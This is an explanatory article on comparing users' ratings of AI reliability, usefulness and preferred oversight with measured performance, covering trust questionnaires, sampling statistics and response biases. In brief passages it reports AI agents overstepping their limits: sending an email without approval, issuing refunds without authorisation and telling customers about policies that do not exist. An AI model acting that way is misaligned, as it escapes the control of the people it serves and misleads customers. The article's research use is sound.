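# Asking Users How Reliable and How Useful an AI System Is: Post-Task Questions Compared with Measured Performance

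## What users are asked, and what the answers can be compared with

Researchers and developers often ask people who have just used an automated system how often it was right, whether it helped, and whether they would let it work unsupervised. Psychologists and engineers have long asked such questions of people working with target detectors and factory controllers. Developers now ask them of people using language models and AI agents, the latter being programs that carry out tasks such as searching files or sending email. The answers are opinions, and they are much more informative alongside measurements of how well the system did, how well the person does alone, and how well the two do together.

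*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) describes a typical session, in which 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Each student first had the agent find a tuition deadline in a folder of receipts, PDFs and financial aid records. After reading the result, the student gave seven ratings from 1 to 5, including how successful and how useful the agent had been, how much the student trusted it, and whether it should ask before acting. The student then gave the same ratings for four more tasks. The file search averaged 4.80 for success and 2.85 for wanting the agent to ask first. When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, the averages were 3.70 and 4.65.

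A success rating of 4.80 out of 5 is higher than one of 3.70, but there is no way to tell whether it is too high, because no measured quantity uses the same 1-to-5 scale. Users can instead be asked to estimate the percentage of a system's outputs that were correct, which can be compared with the measured percentage. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had 107 people review three rounds of 30 images in which a simulated detector had marked human faces. After each round, participants estimated, without counting, the percentage the detector had got right. The true figure was 80% every time, so anyone who answered 70% was ten points too low.

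### Three questions and their measured counterparts

*Perceived reliability* is the user's own estimate of how often the system is correct. *Measured reliability* is the share of cases in which the system was correct, scored against known right answers. The two can be compared only if they cover the same cases. If a user saw 30 images and the developer's figure comes from a benchmark of 10,000 others, the numbers could differ because the images differ, even if the user's estimate was accurate for the 30 images.

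*Perceived utility* is the user's judgement of whether the task goes better with the system than without it. To check this judgement, a researcher needs to know how well the person performs both with the system and alone. A tool that is right 90% of the time may greatly help a beginner but be a nuisance to an expert who is right 99% of the time.

*Mode preference* is the way of working the user says they would choose. In manual work, the person does the task alone. In *supervised operation*, the system proposes or acts while a person checks, approves or can correct it. In *unsupervised operation*, the system's output takes effect without a person checking it first. Some studies ask about finer choices within supervision. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked through seven trials with an AI agent, then described how successful the tasks had seemed and which style of confirmation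 they preferred. A mode preference can be compared with the results people get in each mode and with the mode they pick when the choice is real. However, a preference also depends on what the user cares about, so it is not correct or incorrect in the way a percentage is.

### The 2001 framework

The term "perceived utility" comes from *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. The report proposes a series of steps to explain why people sometimes ignore good automated aids and sometimes follow bad ones.

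1. The aid has some actual reliability. The user does not see it directly, and starts with a *bias toward automation*, an expectation that machines perform almost perfectly. (Students who knew only that a target detector was imperfect still expected it to be right about 93% of the time.) The actual reliability and the bias together produce the perceived reliability of the aid.
2. The user also has some actual reliability when working by hand. *Self-serving biases* distort the user's view of it, usually upwards: people overrate their share of a group's work, for instance, and the number of tasks they can finish in a given time. The result is the perceived reliability of manual operation.
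3. The user compares the two perceived reliabilities. The outcome of the comparison is the perceived utility of the aid, which is high if the aid seems better than the user and low if it seems worse.
4. Perceived utility then pushes the user towards the aid or away from it.

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose an aid is right in 85 cases out of 100 and its user, working alone, in 80. The user rates the aid at 88 and themselves at 92. Relying on the aid would save five errors per hundred cases, yet the user sees a machine four points worse than they are, and works by hand. Engineers now improve the aid to 88, and the user's estimate of it rises to 91. Nothing changes, because 91 is still below 92. Only when the estimate passes 92 does the framework predict a switch. (Dzindolet and colleagues describe a comparison and give no formula; subtraction is the simplest reading of it.)

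They therefore held that the aid's reliability does not by itself predict use. An estimate of reliability means little without a standard to compare it with, and they took that standard to be the user's view of their own ability. They drew on experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, in which participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days and could operate each of three subsystems by hand or automatically. Participants used the automation more when they rated its ability higher relative to their own.

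The framework also offered a way to reconcile results that seemed to conflict, since some experiments had found that people rely more on more reliable systems and others had not. In one flight simulation, participants did two tasks by hand while automation handled a third, and they monitored the automation too little whether it was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that greater reliability increases reliance only when it leads users to rate the aid above themselves. That would fit the flight simulation if participants rated even the weaker automation above themselves, but the paper cites no estimates from those participants that would settle this. Dzindolet and colleagues presented the whole framework as a set of hypotheses to guide research, and it is best read that way.

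In their account, people may also use an aid for reasons other than its perceived utility. If the aid gives its answer before the user has decided, the user may adopt that answer instead of searching for one. Psychologists call this automation bias, which differs from the bias toward automation in step 1. A user who thinks the aid is far superior may also feel dispensable and stop making an effort. Fatigue, boredom and many other tasks make manual work more burdensome, while large rewards or penalties make it more worthwhile.

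The original definition compares the system's accuracy with the user's. This is too narrow for many current tools, because a system that is no more accurate than its user may still save time. The broader wording above, whether the task goes better with the system than by hand, also covers speed and effort, but it requires researchers to decide what "better" means before measuring it.

### Perceived reliability, trust and reliance

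Writers on automation have used "trust" to mean nearly everything discussed so far. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, separate these meanings using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived reliability is a belief. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system when things could go wrong. A mode preference is a stated intention. *Reliance* is behaviour, meaning what the user does with the system's output rather than what they say about it.

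People can be high at one stage of this sequence and low at the next. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe the opposite case, in which someone has little trust in a system but has to rely on it. They add that high reliance is not the same as good judgement. A user who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system will get good results without ever distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones.

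Perceived reliability and trust are closer together, and researchers confuse them more often. Honeycutt and colleagues measured them separately. Besides the percentage estimates, they asked participants how far they agreed with three statements adapted from an established trust scale: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as those of a highly competent person, and that it is easy to follow what the system does. The second is close to a question about utility, and a person could agree with the third about a system that is usually wrong. The original scale treats perceived reliability as one of five parts of trust, alongside technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. Average agreement with such statements can't be compared directly with a measured accuracy such as 80%.

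In some older work, "trust" means perceived reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues call the perceived reliability of the aid "trust in aid", and in another model from the same period, trust is the perceived probability that the system will perform reliably. Readers comparing two studies of "trust" should look up the exact question users were asked in each.

The usual names for the two ways reliance can go wrong, *misuse* and *disuse*, come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse here means relying on a system when it would be better not to, whereas in writing on AI safety the word usually means malicious use. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, recall the lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, whom the court sanctioned after they submitted fictitious judicial authorities generated by an AI system. Disuse is failing to rely on a system when it would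 be better to. Lee and See give the example of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they attribute many of these alarms to designers forgetting how rare the dangerous event is. If an alarm sounds wrongly on only 1% of safe days and a fire breaks out one day in a thousand, the operator will hear about ten false alarms for every real one and may well start ignoring the alarm.

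Researchers cannot identify misuse or disuse just by counting how often people follow a system. Following a system that is right 95% of the time is misuse if the person would have been right 99% of the time alone, without extra time or effort. In the 2001 framework, misuse can come from overestimating the aid's utility and disuse from underestimating it. Researchers therefore have reason to ask people about their own accuracy as well as the system's.

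### Why people want to supervise a system they think is accurate

Users may want to check an answer even when they don't think the system is often wrong. In one task from the OpenClaw sessions, the agent identified which file a student should hand in for a grade, and the students rated its success at 4.80, the same as for the simple file search. Several still wrote that they would check the file themselves before submitting it. Pochampally and colleagues attribute this to the consequences of a mistake, not to doubts about the answer.

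The demand for approval was strongest in the email task. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review, because there might have been context to add or leave out.

The averages alone would not establish this. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the demand for approval may reflect doubts about the email itself. Sending an email is also irreversible, visible to an outsider and socially delicate, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these factors. The students' stated reasons are better evidence. However, demand for the agent to ask first was lowest for the submission check, at 2.40, even though the researchers had classed it as the task with the highest stakes. The student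 still had to hand in the file in that task, so high stakes seem to matter less when the user takes the last step.

The 2001 framework also includes control and responsibility as influences on use, separate from perceived utility. Dzindolet and colleagues let students choose whether a small reward would depend on their own decisions or an aid's. Many chose their own even when the aid had done about equally well. Some wrote that a reward should depend on what they themselves had done. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that others wanted a feeling of control, though the students did not say this.

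The same estimate of reliability can therefore lead to opposite preferences. A person who believes an agent is right in 98 cases out of 100 might let it run a hundred file searches unchecked, since two failures would waste a few minutes, but insist on approving each of a hundred emails, since two bad ones would reach other people. A researcher who asks only which mode the person prefers cannot infer how reliable that person thinks the agent is.

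### Why ask, when the system keeps logs

Organisations ask these questions to help them make decisions about adoption, oversight and product design. After the OpenClaw sessions, 9 of the 20 students said they would restrict the agent to low-risk personal tasks, and 7 said they would use it for many everyday tasks. These answers give a rough forecast of adoption. Fifteen students wanted better previews before the agent acted, and the researchers' first design recommendation was to show a preview before any action that is irreversible or visible to others.

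Logs of real use are larger and cheaper than any survey, but they record what people did and little about what people believed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Users might approve because the command looks safe, because the agent has been right so far, or out of habit. Anthropic suspected habit and tested this by inserting one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it. The company then replaced user approval with automated checks as the default.

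The experiment shows that approval is poor evidence of careful review, but it doesn't show what the testers thought. Some may have read the command and judged it harmless, and others may never have read it. Better information about risk might help the first group but would do little for the second, who might do better with fewer interruptions.

Conversation records have the same gap. Biswas and Lin classified users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with AI assistants by whether the user accepted the previous answer, asked for support or disputed it. They counted users as accepting an answer if they carried on with no visible check. The data don't include clicks on sources or browsing elsewhere, so a user who confirmed the answer in another window can look the same in the records as one who believed it without checking.

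## Measuring how well the system, the user and the pair perform

Researchers have to establish separately whether the system was right, because they can't tell from logs or ratings. Ideally, they do this before drafting a questionnaire, because the questions worth asking depend on what the study can measure.

### Four measurements on comparable cases

A study needs to measure how often the user is right alone, how often the system is right alone, how often the final result is right when the user supervises the system, and how much time or money each way of working takes. The third figure cannot be calculated from the first two. If a user is right 80% of the time and a system 85%, a user who catches every error will produce near-perfect work, while one who overrules good answers and accepts bad ones may do worse than either alone.

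*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured the accuracy of the system, the user and the pair on the same 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. It used two language models from 2024, one much stronger than the other. Working alone, the stronger model was 25 percentage points more accurate, but when people answered the questions by chatting with the models, the gap shrank to less than 10 points. Users described the problems less completely than the benchmark did. They also sometimes caught a model's mistakes, and the weaker model made more of them. Both models are long out of date, so the study's design is now more useful than its results.

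The system's measured accuracy on its own also depends on how researchers test it. Chang and colleagues found that the models' accuracy differed from that of users working with them by 21 points on average when the models had to answer with a single letter, and by 10 points when they could answer freely, as they did in the chats. Researchers should therefore test the system with the same version, settings and response format that users will get.

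To measure how users perform alone, Chang and colleagues had some participants answer each question themselves before consulting the model, which gives a before-and-after comparison for the same person and question. But committing to an answer first may change how someone uses the model, so other participants went straight to the chat. In either design, researchers should randomly assign which cases people do alone and which they do with the system, because otherwise one condition may get the easier cases.

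Averages can also hide which questions the benefit comes from. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compares joint accuracy with the AI's own accuracy on each question and finds that users can benefit even on questions the AI alone usually gets wrong, a benefit they could not get by simply copying its answer.

Comparing how long a job takes with and without AI requires timing the same job from start to finish in both cases. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses records of professional tasks timed this way. The time for an expert working with AI includes setting up, prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, and the time for an expert working alone includes reading the sources and checking the result.

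Estimates of how much time an AI system saves can be far too high if they leave out the time spent reviewing its output. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that the average task takes 404 minutes by hand. The model GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster, but an expert needed 109 minutes to review it, and graders preferred it to the human version only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% by hand, the average task takes about 4 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or roughly 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated this figure without timing anyone working this way. An expert who repaired a weak draft instead of starting again might do better.

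Completion times also mean little unless the remaining errors are counted. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts using the same AI draft for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in it. Lijo recommends that auditors check the finished work from both conditions without knowing which condition each piece came from. The results then give a break-even correction time per error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes for every three extra errors, so it saves time overall only if correcting an error takes less than 600 minutes.

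### The reliability that each user met

A system's *nominal reliability* is its long-run or advertised rate of being correct. Its *experienced reliability* is its rate of being correct on the cases a particular user saw. A user's estimate should be compared with experienced reliability, because chance can make the two rates differ a lot.

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and each user sees ten cases. About one user in nine will see ten correct outputs, and about one in eight will see six or fewer. A user who sees six correct outputs and answers "60%" has described those ten cases accurately, but will seem to be 20 points too low if the answer is compared with the 80% rate.

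A standard formula gives the size of this spread. Multiply the share correct by the share wrong, divide by the number of cases, take the square root and double it. For 40 cases at a true 80%, the result is about 12 points, so roughly 95% of users would experience a reliability between 68% and 92%. For ten cases it is about 25 points, twice as wide. (That range runs from 55% to an impossible 105%, which shows how rough the formula is for small numbers.)

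Researchers who simulate a system can remove the problem by fixing the number of errors, as Honeycutt and colleagues did by making their face detector exactly 80% correct in every round. With a live system, they have to save and score the outputs each user saw. Running the same tasks again later is a poor substitute because the results can change. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 attempt simulated retail service tasks four times each. It succeeded in 79% of attempts, but it completed only 58% of the tasks correctly all four times.

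Sampling noise still matters when judging the system in general, for example whether it is good enough to run unsupervised. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual plus-or-minus range is often too narrow for small tests and has zero width when every answer is right. They recommend alternatives including the Wilson interval, which common statistics software can calculate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for right-or-wrong data. The Wilson interval is 49% to 94% for eight correct out of ten, and 72% to 100% for ten out of ten.

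For systems that have made no errors so far, Lijo estimates the highest plausible error rate with an older rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of cases checked. A system with 40 correct results could still plausibly be wrong about 7% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that it errs less than 1% of the time takes about 300 cases, all correct.

### One detector, several percentages

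Even when every case has been scored, "how often was it right?" can have several correct answers. When a system looks for a target, such as a tumour or a weapon in a bag, each case has one of four outcomes. If the target is present, an alarm is a *hit* and no alarm is a *miss*. If the target is absent, an alarm is a *false alarm* and no alarm is a *correct rejection*.

For example, a detector might screen 1,000 items, 50 of which are targets, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. This means it flags 90% of the targets and 10% of the harmless items.

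| | Target | No target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 hits | 95 false alarms | 140 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 855 correct rejections | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Overall accuracy* is the share of all cases that are hits or correct rejections, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alarms that are right, 45 out of 140, or 32%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of silences that are right, 855 out of 860, or 99%.

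A user who attends mainly to alarms may therefore reasonably answer "a third". A researcher who compared that answer with the detector's 90% accuracy would wrongly conclude that the user had greatly underestimated it. High accuracy also doesn't show that the detector is useful, since a broken one that never sounded would be right 95% of the time.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common targets are, as with the fire alarm described earlier. If 500 of the 1,000 items were targets, the same detector would produce 450 hits and 50 false alarms, so 90% of its alarms would be right. Targets are usually far more common in laboratory studies than in real work, so the alarms participants see may be right much more often than those real operators see.

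People who know the technical figures still confuse them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes breast cancer screening in which the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for the share of positive tests that are correct often give the 80% detection rate instead.

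Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested whether it matters which figures users are given. Sixty students controlled a simulated swarm of drones, using a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while also looking for a person in the drones' photographs. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, so they lost points on the steering task when they checked the photographs. A detector said "Danger" when it registered a threat. Each student did 50 trials with a detector that was right 74% of the time and 50 with one that was right 90% of the time.

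One group was told the detector's overall accuracy, another its two predictive values, and a third its hit rate and correct rejection rate (the share of threat-free trials in which it stayed silent). All three groups first practised calculating their figures. In the table, "silences left unchecked" is the share of silent trials in which students neither looked at the photographs nor reported a threat. The score is the average per trial, out of 15.

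| Figures disclosed | Detector | Values told | Silences left unchecked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Weaker | 74% | 47% | 10.58 |
| Predictive values | Weaker | 54% of alarms, 92% of silences | 84% | 10.97 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | Weaker | 87% and 69% | 38% | 9.93 |
| Overall accuracy | Stronger | 90% | 80% | 12.15 |
| Predictive values | Stronger | 78% of alarms, 97% of silences | 91% | 12.22 |
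| Hit and correct rejection rates | Stronger | 93% and 89% | 60% | 11.38 |

Students who heard the hit and correct rejection rates had the lowest total scores. They detected threats about as accurately as the others but steered worse, which Du and colleagues attribute to unnecessary checking. Users can judge how far to believe an alarm or a silence directly from a predictive value. To judge this from a hit rate, they also need to know how common threats are, which the students had to guess. The groups did not differ clearly in their trust ratings or in how they responded to alarms.

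The experiment by Du and colleagues had no group that was told nothing about the detector's reliability. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) added one in a follow-up with 78 people and a detector that was right 70% of the time. Disclosing the predictive values had no significant effect on total scores, although informed participants settled on a way of working somewhat sooner. Participants in both experiments could learn from the result of every trial, so disclosure may matter more where such feedback is missing. Du and colleagues also asked students how reliable they thought the detector was, but did not report the answers. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about what to tell users, but doesn't show which percentage users have in mind when a researcher asks them for one.

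### Deciding what counts as right

A detector's output can be checked against a label, but people have to judge the quality of a legal memo or a spreadsheet. In GDPval, experts ranked work without being told who or what had produced it, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Since experts differ this often, a user who disagrees with a single grader is not necessarily wrong. At least two people should grade the work without knowing the user's estimate, and the study should report how often they agree.

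The standard for counting work as right also has to be clear. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to a human's. The experts judged GPT-5's work unfit for use in about 29% of their ratings, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic. In 23%, they thought it was better than the human's. In most of the rest, they found it acceptable but weaker. A user could fairly count acceptable work as right even though it lost on the benchmark.

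Partial success raises the same problem. An agent that completes four of five steps has made 80% progress but may have delivered nothing usable. One solution is to define a few levels of success in advance, such as "usable as is", "usable after corrections" and "unusable", and to give users and graders the same definitions.

A correct final result can also hide unacceptable behaviour by an agent along the way. The agent might issue a valid refund without the required authorisation, or tell the customer about a policy that doesn't exist. Cao and colleagues looked for such violations by three language models acting as agents in simulated airline and retail service. Depending on the model and setting, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained at least one violation. GPT-5 did most of the grading for violations, including of its own runs, though the researchers also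 analysed 131 cases by hand.

Some broken rules don't matter to users. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes *AgentPex*, a checking tool that found violations in 48 of 58 runs with perfect outcome scores. One common violation was sending the user a message and calling a software tool in the same step, which few customers would notice or mind. Researchers should therefore score the agent's results and conduct separately, and decide beforehand which violations turn a success into a failure. A single "success" score would penalise users who noticed that the agent had exceeded its authority.

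The answer key may be wrong too. Cao and colleagues found tasks whose official solution left out valid ways to complete them, and others that agents passed by accident because of faults in the simulated customer. Chang and colleagues took questions that other researchers had already screened for errors, ran a stronger model on them, and manually inspected the ones it got wrong.

### Outcomes that users never learn

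Users can base an estimate only on what they can find out. In the 1,000-item example, a user who investigates every alarm and ignores every silence learns that 45 of the 140 alarms were right. The user never learns about the five missed targets and has no direct evidence about the other 855 silences.

In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014), sixty students operated a simulated mining drill while an alarm told them when a cart in a hidden window was ready to send. The best alarm caught 91% of ready carts and the worst 67%, but students were not told about the misses. Those with the worst alarm did not make significantly more unprompted checks of the window than the others. Zuniga and colleagues suggest that announcing misses might change this. However, checking also took little effort, and the students did not estimate the alarm's reliability, so their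 behaviour is only indirect evidence of what they had noticed.

For each case, researchers should record whether the user could learn the outcome and, if so, whether they learned it before being asked about reliability. Researchers can then calculate measured reliability for all cases and again for only those whose outcomes the user could see before the question. If a user's estimate matches the second figure but not the first, this suggests missing information rather than poor judgement. Researchers can also reveal every outcome before asking, but if users at work never get that feedback, the participants' estimates will probably be better informed than theirs.

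## Wording the accuracy question and limiting response bias

Once researchers know how often the system was right on the cases each user saw, they can ask the user to estimate that figure, but many studies ask for something else. Six forms of question are common, and only some let researchers calculate how far the user's answer is above or below the measured figure.

### Six forms of the accuracy question

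The simplest way to word the accuracy question is to ask for a count of correct answers. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system. After each batch of ten reviews, participants were asked "on how many tasks do you estimate the AI advice to be correct?" The advice was right on eight of every ten, and the average answer was 5.8. The *signed error* is perceived reliability minus measured reliability, here −2.2 out of ten, or −22 percentage points. The negative sign means that users underestimated the system.

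Researchers can also ask users to estimate the number of errors. Dzindolet and colleagues had students predict how many errors a target detector would make in 200 trials. The average prediction was about 14, which corresponds to the 93% expected accuracy mentioned earlier. Error counts suit very reliable systems because "3 in 1,000" is easier to picture than "99.7%". Asking about errors rather than correct answers may bring failures to mind, even though both questions ask for the same information. A study should use one version throughout, or give each version to a random half of the users and compare the answers.

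A percentage works equally well if it refers to definite cases and a definite standard. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used a trust scale for robots with the item "What percent of the time was the robot reliable". If a robot ran smoothly all session but gave wrong answers half the time, one person might reasonably say 100% and another 50%. The scale has several such items about different qualities, so their average is a percentage but not an estimate of accuracy.

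Some researchers ask users about the next output. In three experiments published in 2022, Hutchinson and colleagues had students classify ships with automated advice, and after every ship asked "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" The answer is a forecast, so it also reflects what the user expects to change. A user who has just seen a good system start to fail should give a figure below its past accuracy. A single forecast is also hard to score, because the next output is either right or wrong. Researchers need many forecasts to check whether about 80% of outputs were correct when users said 80%. In a simulation, they can compare each answer with the probability they programmed.

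A conditional question covers only one kind of output, such as alarms. For example, in a 1995 experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage described a group of women with positive mammograms and asked, "How many of these women do you expect to actually have breast cancer?" The matching measure is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Participants reasoned correctly in 46% of answers when the figures were counts of women and in 16% when they were percentages. This result may not fully apply to users of a system, who recall experience instead of calculating from given figures, but it is still a reason to prefer counts.

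The sixth form is a statement with an agreement scale. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with a simulated AI and then rated statements such as "I believe the AI is a competent performer" on a seven-point scale. These ratings, like the success ratings from the OpenClaw sessions, have no measured counterpart.

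### Why a trust score of 5.2 cannot be too high

The AI in the maze experiments was right exactly 80% of the time. Suppose its users had rated its competence 5.2 out of 7 on average. Two users who both believe it is right 80% of the time might choose different ratings, one a 4 because one wrong exit in five is poor, the other a 6 because the mazes were hard. The step from 5 to 6 may also mean something different from the step from 6 to 7. Averaging over many users does not remove these problems.

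Such scores can still support comparisons. If researchers randomly assign users to two versions of a system and one scores 5.2 and the other 4.1, users probably think better of the first, though they may be overestimating both.

Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to give trust scores a fixed meaning. In their surveys, 938 people watched short videos about facial recognition, used for either policing or payments, and rated nine statements on a five-point scale. Participants then picked a phrase to describe their trust, from "I trust it completely" downwards. Beltrão and colleagues used these phrases to divide the scores into ranges, and labelled averages of 2.30 or less "undertrust" and averages of 3.61 or more "overtrust". The "overtrust" label depends on their assumption that complete trust is usually excessive. They did not measure how well the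 systems worked, so a person who scores 3.7 may be right about an excellent system. They offer the ranges only as a first guide, but a reader who sees "overtrust" in a results table could easily take it for a measured error.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). Users rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". The other seven include "The system has integrity", "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system". Only one or two of the twelve measure something close to perceived reliability.

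The trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues is less well validated than its popularity suggests. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, lists the original paper as meeting 6 of 13 points of good practice. Jian and colleagues had people rate single words related to trust and later turned the words into statements, but they did not report whether the finished statements measured trust.

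Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found at least 100 reports that had used the questionnaire unaltered. They tested whether it biases answers and found that ratings lean towards the positive end. An average above the midpoint of 4 is therefore weak evidence that users think well of a system. A comparison between two versions of a system is less affected, provided the bias raises both scores about equally.

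Researchers also disagree about how to score the twelve-item trust questionnaire. The usual method reverses the negative items, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averages all twelve. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, advise strongly against this. They showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that behaved well or badly, and found that two scores, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than one. They also recommend dropping the items on wariness and familiarity. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two groups of items but suspect that the split may come from the negative wording, and they still use a single average.

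Combining trust and distrust items into one score can change the result. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, the well-behaved chatbot averaged 4.53 on the six remaining trust items and 2.13 on the four remaining distrust items. Reversing the distrust items and averaging all ten gives 5.07, so the same answers now seem to show half a point more trust. Reporting the two scores separately avoids this and still lets readers combine them.

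Small changes to a questionnaire also prevent comparisons between studies. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), for example, dropped the familiarity item and used five points instead of seven. Different questionnaires may not measure the same thing, as *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) found when it compared the Jian scale with another popular one.

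The Jian scale's twelve statements are too many to repeat during a task, so researchers have produced shorter forms. McGrath and colleagues kept three of the statements, on confidence, reliability and trust. In two experiments with about 180 people each, the short form distinguished good from bad AI assistants and predicted whether people said they would follow the assistant's recommendations. But the participants only read descriptions of the assistants, and the researchers did not measure behaviour. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) has since used the three statements after a real task, in which people judged whether AI answers were true.

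Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, compared trust with behaviour. They gave 385 people AI advice about a medical scenario and recorded who changed their decision to match it. Trust scores on the full questionnaire had a correlation of 0.37 with following the advice, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. People with higher scores followed the advice more often, but with many exceptions. The four-item short form gave nearly the same scores as the full questionnaire.

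A questionnaire with a short title may measure something other than trust, or trust combined with other things. The validated six-item form in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for example, measures whether users think a system shares their values. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* combines truthfulness with privacy, fairness and legal compliance in one score for language models. Everett, Claessens and colleagues note in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) that many trust scales mix judgements of capability with willingness to rely on the system.

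A trust questionnaire is worth adding to a numeric estimate when users might hesitate to rely on the system for reasons other than its errors, such as doubts about the developer's motives, or when the study has to be comparable with earlier ones. It adds little if the only issue is whether users know how often the system fails. Kohn et al. (2021) criticise the habit of inventing new trust measures without validating them, and Scharowski and colleagues consider single questions poorly suited to complex attitudes. Neither objection applies strongly to "how many of the 30 were correct?", because that question concerns one narrow quantity and has a known answer.

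### Biases that come from being asked

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. In a 2010 review of questionnaire design, Krosnick and Presser report that across ten studies an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. A ten-point gap could easily exceed the difference between two versions of a product. Asking users for a number removes the problem because there is no statement to agree with. If statements are necessary, half should be favourable and half unfavourable.

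People also adjust answers to make themselves look good, which is called *social desirability* bias. In studies of AI it could work in either direction, because some users will not want to seem gullible and others will not want to seem behind the times. In a telephone survey reported by Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), the share of people who said they had voted was about 20 percentage points lower when the method concealed each person's answer. Concealment made no such difference in their internet surveys. The size of the effect will not carry over to questions about software, but it will probably still help to let users answer alone on a screen and to promise that their manager will not see individual answers.

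Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to hear. In *Yours is Better!* (2012), Dell and colleagues showed 450 people in Bangalore two versions of a technology and let them believe that the interviewer had developed one. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's version, even when the two were identical, and five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner who needed a translator. Developers who interview users about their own product should expect something similar. Having someone else ask, and concealing which version is new, is better. Neutral language also helps. Vasconcelos and colleagues always called their system "the AI" and its outputs "suggestions" to avoid raising or lowering trust.

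Users can rate a system more favourably when the system itself presents the questions. In 1999, Nass, Moon and Carney had 30 people work with a computer and then evaluate it on the same machine, on an identical machine across the room or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine gave more favourable and more uniform ratings, as people do when the person whose work they are judging asks for their opinion. A second experiment with 30 people and talking computers had the same result. These experiments were small and used old machines, but a chatbot that ends a conversation with "How accurate was I?" closely recreates the situation. A separate form, not worded as if the system were asking, avoids this with almost no extra effort.

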